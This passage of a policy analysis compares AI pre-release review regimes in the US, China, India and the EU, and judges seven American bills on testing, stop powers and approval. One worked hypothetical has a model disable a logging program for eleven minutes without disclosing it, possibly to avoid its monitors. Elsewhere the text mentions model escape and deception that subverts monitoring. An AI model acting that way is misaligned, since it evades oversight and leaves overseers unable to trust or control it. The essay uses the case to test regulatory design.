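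*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on October 13. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. The second question matters for the UK institute, whose tests of GPT-6 Astra were among the most informative by any public body.

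Conner and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both call the arrangement de facto licensing. The description fits in one respect, because a developer that ignores the framework risks an export-control order. But approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell describe it, also requires the regulator to use the test data to decide on the release, and nobody outside the process can confirm that this happens. Without a public list of reviewed models, outsiders also cannot count how often a review delayed a release or led to a change. Developers themselves made the two best-known decisions to hold back models since August, the one over GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in November.

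On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

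Under the accord, an auditor reports to a board committee, which could help when warning signs would otherwise not reach the people who decide on a release. The accord does nothing to stop a board that has read the warning and wants to go ahead. The company also hires the auditor, and may choose one that asks few questions. Two months is too short to judge the results, and the public may not learn much more over a longer period because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

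### China's review before public launch

China has the largest working system of AI review before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Before offering the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilize people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. This requirement covers nearly every general chatbot. In practice, what the law calls a filing is closer to approval, because officials review the material, can test the model with their own questions and can withhold acceptance.

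A technical standard of February 2024 sets out what the assessment should contain. The developer checks samples of its training data and prepares at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main test uses at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

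These rules are clear, and a company can check its own result before it applies. The second refusal limit is a good idea that other regulators could copy, because it stops a developer from passing simply by making the model refuse everything. But the pass marks make sense only for harms that are tolerable in small numbers. A model that just meets the 95 percent standard answers one forbidden question in 20. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried 14 different questions would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer:

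1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

For an offensive remark that may be acceptable. For instructions to make a biological weapon it would not be.

The standard also advises developers to pay attention to more extreme dangers, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these, so a misaligned model could pass if it answered political questions correctly.

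The system has not stopped the industry from growing. The first chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and the total more than doubled in 2025. Products that build on an accepted model can use a simpler local registration. This suggests that a government can review many services if the tests are standardized, but it doesn't show that a government could review frontier models for catastrophic risks at the same pace. Most of these services are far from the frontier, and checking a sample of answers is much easier than finding out whether a model can hide its abilities.

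The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover a company's internal use or research, or services offered only abroad. A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download without first launching a chatbot in China. The approval requirement therefore doesn't cover the stages where a model is most likely to be stolen, escape or be released irreversibly.

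The first group of risks in China's rules includes content that threatens state power or the socialist system, so officials who refuse to approve a chatbot because of its political answers are applying the rules as written. A democratic government might adopt the same procedure for different reasons, and later officials could add political content to the list of risks. A law that limits the grounds for refusal to specified physical, biological and cyber harms would make that harder.

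### India's permission rule

India's attempt to require approval for some AI models lasted two weeks. In late February 2024, a government minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. In a March 1 advisory, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before making "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models available to Indian users, and to label the models as possibly unreliable.

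The advisory didn't specify how much testing was enough, where to apply or how long a decision would take. It had no threshold, so as written it applied to a student's chatbot as well as a frontier model. Start-ups and investors protested. Within days the responsible minister said the rule was meant for large platforms and didn't apply to start-ups, although the advisory hadn't stated this. On March 15 the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

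The ministry had announced a veto over models without any tests to base it on, a combination that Carpenter and Ezell expect to work badly. It also had no staff or procedure ready to handle applications. The quick reversal limited the damage, but the rule would have been hard to apply fairly had it survived. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so officials could have refused any model they disliked. The timing also made many people suspect that Gemini's answer about Modi was the reason for the rule.

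### The European Union's powers after release

The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach, imposing detailed duties on developers without requiring them to apply for general permission. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to provide technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

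The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require access to it, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that could be billions of euros, far more than California's $1 million.

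These rules do not require developers to get the Commission's agreement before releasing a model. Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice have promised to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, though in some cases they may send the full report up to 15 working days later. The office can therefore learn about a danger the developer has found, but often only after people are already using the model.

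The Commission's process is slower than the American order. The Commission would normally request information about a model like Fable 5, perhaps evaluate it, and discuss the problem with the developer before asking for a restriction. Those steps could well have prevented an unnecessary shutdown over a jailbreak that turned out to add nothing to existing tools, but they might have taken far too long for one that exposed Mythos 5's full abilities.

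Companies know the rules, and the European Commission has to give a developer a hearing before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. These protections make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, though the Commission still has considerable discretion over which models to investigate first. Its powers are weakest for open weights, which people can copy long before it has gathered evidence.

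## Judging the American bills and drafts by the same questions

Seven proposals circulating in Washington would give the federal government more power over frontier models. Only two would clearly require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The others would require testing, let the government stop a model that threatens a catastrophe, or leave open whether developers need permission.

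The table's entries for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 and the FRONTIER Act of 2026 come from their full public texts. The entries for the American AI Security Act, the draft by Senate leaders, Anthropic's draft and Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework come from press reports, which don't cover all of the questions. For a Senate bill that would create a safety board, the table gives only the board's 45 days of access.

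| Proposal | Who is covered | Stage | Who tests | Who decides | Who must prove what | At the deadline | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations | Before release outside the company | Department of Energy | The developer, once it has taken part | Developer: that it took part | No deadline for tests | No clause |
| FRONTIER Act | The same threshold, with more duties for bigger spenders | Any, including training and internal use | Developer, auditors, licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary: imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses | After a final order |
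| American AI Security Act | Foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | Before release and after substantial changes | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA, through its recommendations | Developer: that it carried them out | Developer may release | Not reported |
| Senate safety board bill | – | – | Board, with 45 days' access | – | – | – | – |
| Senate leaders' draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Before release | In dispute | Federal government | Not reported | Not reported | Company can sue |
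| Anthropic's draft | Developers of frontier models | Release or use | Developer and registered evaluators | A federal judge | Commerce: imminent risk of mass harm | Not reported | Needed before any halt |
| Jayapal's framework | "AI companies", undefined | Before operating, and before releasing high-risk systems | Government facilities | Congress or a new authority | Developer: that the system is safe | Charter expires after 10 years | Not reported |

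### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework would have required developers to get a license, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. They could not release the system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

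The ban applies only to developers that fail to cooperate, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before they reach the market. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, and the department doesn't have to finish its tests or agree to the release. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving a government report that described a serious danger.

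The lack of a deadline could also hurt developers. A developer with an unanswered request for information is arguably not in compliance, so an official who disliked a model could delay it by repeatedly asking for more material. The official would never have to issue a refusal, so the developer would have no formal decision to challenge. Since the bill has no clause on court review, the developer would have to rely on general administrative law.

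The sponsors want the program to give Congress evidence on which to base later rules. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog, notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers, but predicts that compulsory disclosure backed by fines will "morph into an active regulatory effort". It also notes that the bill provides no new money. That may be the more serious problem, because a department without enough testers would produce little evidence for Congress.

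### Powers to stop a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other original sponsors, two from each party. Obernolte wants to give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting the public, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

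The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer, which has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations, must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and has revenue above $50 million over the same period. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
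- A very large frontier developer has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion. It must also hire a verifier, a private organization that holds a license from the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

A large developer also may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts with the department. The bill licenses the evaluators, but it only registers developers, since officials would not judge a developer's safety before it started work.

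The verifiers would have considerable access. They could see unredacted records and examine internal use, and they could report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier would lose its license if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give it a reason to report problems, although the developer chooses which verifier to hire.

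The bill also sets out how verifiers should weigh safety against usefulness. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In principle, this answers a question that a test result alone can't settle, but private evaluators would choose the values, and the bill doesn't require them to use the same ones.

When a verifier recommends a change, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not directly penalize a developer for rejecting the recommendation, though Commerce could try to write rules that require developers to follow it. Without such a rule, a verifier could tell the government that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, and the developer could still release it unless the Secretary of Commerce used the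 bill's emergency power.

Under that power, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from specified causes, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that a risk qualifies if it exists now, even if the deaths might come much later. A court might disagree, and the strength of the power depends on which reading courts accept.

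The Secretary can begin with a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days to decide and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses on day 45. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

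This process is much more orderly than the private letter that took Fable 5 off the market in June. The Secretary would have to tell the developer the basis for the order and the conditions for ending it, notify Congress within three days, and publish any final order with necessary redactions. But the developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. A model could therefore stay offline for 45 days without court review on any other grounds, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline.

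The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to avoid the hearing could still try to justify an export-control order on other grounds, such as espionage.

Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, the government could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's longer list includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

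Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to Commerce, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before acting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a judge may review the order later. Requiring a judge to agree first protects a developer against a political or careless shutdown, and Anthropic has good reason to want that protection after June. It also means the government has to win an argument about disputed technical evidence before it can stop anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

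### Prior approval by the NSA or by charter

The American AI Security Act comes closer to the FDA's procedure. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release, and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30.

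The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The agency would not have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. But if the government failed to complete the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so this is an approval requirement with a deemed-approval rule.

How often the NSA would miss its deadline depends on its staff and on what counts as a substantial modification. Suppose ten developers each release a substantially modified version every seven weeks. If each review takes 30 days, the NSA will have about six open at any time (10 × 30/49). If each takes 60 days, the NSA will have about twelve open, and some developers will submit their next version before the review of the last one is finished.

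Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The NSA has hacking expertise that few other agencies can match. But it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, so it would be reviewing tools it might want to use itself. The reported scope doesn't include deception or other signs of misalignment unless they bear on one of the listed threats.

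Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework and not a bill, would go much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would decide whether AI companies valued at $1 billion or more could do business, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. A high-risk system would have to be shown to be safe in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order a shutdown directly. The Act is the only one of the seven proposals that clearly combines a developer license, model approval and an emergency stop power.

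Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan supports the framework because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business. Beyond safety, the framework would separate AI companies from cloud and chip companies, put a union representative on their boards, and restrict their use of copyrighted works. Someone who wants only the safety provisions would have to accept the other provisions or fight over them.

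Leaving the largest companies' charters to Congress is a weakness. Legislators are poorly placed to judge technical evidence, and could refuse a charter because they disliked a company's politics or its chief executive. A charter also lasts ten years, while a frontier model may have a successor within weeks, so safety would depend almost entirely on the approval of individual systems. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't yet clear which businesses would need a charter.

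### Two Senate proposals that could go either way

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill for the most capable models, but no text was public as of September. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to that account, developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

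The draft's power to block a release would amount to model approval if every covered developer has to wait for a decision. If developers may release their models unless an official intervenes, it would be a power to stop a model that officials can use early. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

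The Senate safety board bill would give a board 45 days of access, which would let it find some dangers that the developer missed. Access alone amounts to compulsory testing, and the bill would create an approval requirement only if the developer had to wait for the board's consent.

A different bill, which Senator Mark Warner published in July, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines a frontier model as any model, or system combining several models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, or that someone *could modify* to do so (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition is useful because it would include a small model like o1-mini if it were dangerous, and the pair of separately harmless models that Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined. But developers would be less certain whether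 it covers their models, because they can count operations far more easily than they can predict what others could turn a model into.

The bills that rely on compute are hard to correct. Under Hawley–Blumenthal, a new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise its threshold but not lower it. Commerce could therefore exempt more companies as computing gets cheaper, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models that need less compute, which is the more worrying trend.

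### One unexplained result under three bills

Suppose a very large developer has a model that passed every official test, but during internal use it once switched off a logging program for eleven minutes without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Engineers repeated the task 2,000 times, and the model never did it again. If those attempts were independent, the rate for this task is probably below 0.15 percent, but nobody knows what caused the first case. It may have been a software fault, or the model may have been avoiding its monitors. The developer wants to release the model in three weeks.

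**Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill**, the developer has joined the program and handed over everything the Department of Energy requested. The bill requires the developer to supply information only on request, so if nobody asks about incidents during internal use, it has no clear duty to mention this one. If the department learns of the incident, its testers can investigate and include it in their report, but the developer may still release the model. The department could delay the release by requesting more records, but it cannot block it on the grounds that the incident remains unexplained.

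**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the developer first has to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. The definition includes loss of control, and also a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one of these incidents has occurred, and a developer that honestly suspects a software fault may conclude that it lacks those facts.

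The verifier could discover the eleven-minute gap in the logs, but its next regular report might be months away. If it concluded that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have to tell the government within seven days. Even then, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk to act, and the gap is far from enough to show one, so the release would go ahead on time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues more generally that developers would have to report some incidents that did no harm, while the government could act only on very large ones.

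The developer's own safety framework could change that. Large developers must follow the framework they publish, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. If this developer had promised not to release a model with an unexplained sign of evasion, the release would be illegal, and the Attorney General would not have to prove that a catastrophe was near. But the developer could amend the promise first, and would have up to 30 days after a material change to publish a justification. To prevent this, Commerce, which sets the minimum requirements for frameworks, should require developers to resolve any such sign, or get an outside opinion on it, before release.

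**Under the American AI Security Act**, the developer would have to wait for the NSA, so the three-week plan would probably fail. The Commerce Department's rules would determine whether the agency heard about the logging program, because the incident happened during internal use rather than in a safety test. If it did, it could recommend an independent investigation or tighter monitoring, and the developer would generally have to comply before release. But the NSA would need to connect the incident to one of the threats in the bill, perhaps by arguing that a model able to disable logs could help a hacker. If the agency neither explained the incident nor finished its review within 60 days, the developer could release the model.

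Only the NSA bill would let officials hold back the model because of a doubt, and only until the time limit expired. Anthropic's draft would give the same result as the FRONTIER Act, but an order would be even less likely because a judge would have to agree first. Jayapal's framework is the most likely to keep the model off the market because the developer would have to demonstrate that the model is safe, but the framework doesn't specify what would count as a demonstration.

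### How far each power reaches

A stop power mainly reaches the accepted-risk route, and only when the evidence of danger is strong. The calculation used for licensing shows how much the standard of proof matters. There, a license with full disclosure cut the chance of a dangerous release from 0.80 to 0.52. Replace the license with a stop power that officials can use only on proof of an imminent catastrophe, and suppose that one detected danger in four yields proof that clear. Keep the other values the same, including the 10 percent chance that the regulator finds a danger the developer missed and the 80 percent chance that it acts on proof. The chance of a dangerous release becomes

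0.50 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.8) + 0.30 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.49 + 0.24 = 0.73

The "one in four" figure is invented, but any similar figure would leave most of the accepted-risk route open. The calculation also omits that officials can use a stop power after release, when real incidents have made the danger clearer. But stopping a model after release, like any withdrawal, does little about open weights or a sudden catastrophe.

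Approval with a deadline falls in between. If the NSA failed to finish 40 percent of its reviews, and dangerous models were as likely as others to be among them, the chance would be 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.80, or about 0.63. This assumes that the reviews cover every kind of danger, but the reviews in the bill do not.

For the undetected route, the quality of the tests matters more than the legal power behind them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is useful here even though it lacks a veto. It would give government testers access to the weights and training data, require red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and encourage blind evaluations, all of which might reveal something the developer overlooked. A legislator who wanted real approval regulation could combine that testing program with the Gottheimer–Lawler bill's power to refuse approval, and drop the rule that allows a model to be released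 if the deadline passes.

### The fight over state laws

Much of the opposition from safety groups concerns preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan began in June with a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

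The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but the override has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois acts among the laws it targets. The bill's wording also covers state requirements for certification, registration "or other approval" in connection with training or releasing a model. It would therefore probably stop states from setting up their own licensing systems for frontier models, and it doesn't create a federal one.

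The sponsors' reason is that developers should not have to follow different rules in different states, and the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) presents a uniform national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. The argument is fair when applied to audits and reports, because 50 versions would be expensive and regulators would learn little from them. It is weaker for approval, because states would give up a power that Congress hasn't used. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law, yet its own draft would override some state laws. Jayapal's framework would let states adopt stricter rules.

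### Prospects after the November elections

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of all these bills will have to reintroduce them. In the remaining weeks, restrictions on chip exports are more likely to pass than any of the seven, because lawmakers from both parties want to attach them to the annual defense bill.

Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to choose which bills get hearings, but most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down AI as "negative forces", and his June executive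 order expressly avoids mandatory approval.

Under the new majorities, Thune and Cruz will also lose control of the Senate floor and the Commerce Committee, so their negotiations with Klobuchar may matter less. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Politico's account, as summarized by Lau and colleagues, describes a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors. This version meets Carson's main objection but risks losing Obernolte, the Republican whose backing made the bill bipartisan. None of the reported changes would require approval before release.

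The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, who also describe several more drastic competing proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu would have the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. A new House caucus on AI safety, with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members, also plans to help write bills.

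Congress is further from agreement on who should do the work. Different proposals give the main role to the Department of Energy, the Commerce Department, the NSA, a federal judge or a new agency, and each choice favors a different congressional committee. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their authority.

Disclosure, outside audits and some form of emergency stop power look easiest to pass together. Obernolte, Trahan and Anthropic all support versions of this package, and their thresholds for deaths and damage match. Compulsory approval has a few Republican supporters, such as Lawler, but it would need many more, or a president willing to reverse his policy. Trump's administration was considering mandatory clearance as recently as May, so another serious incident could change its position again.
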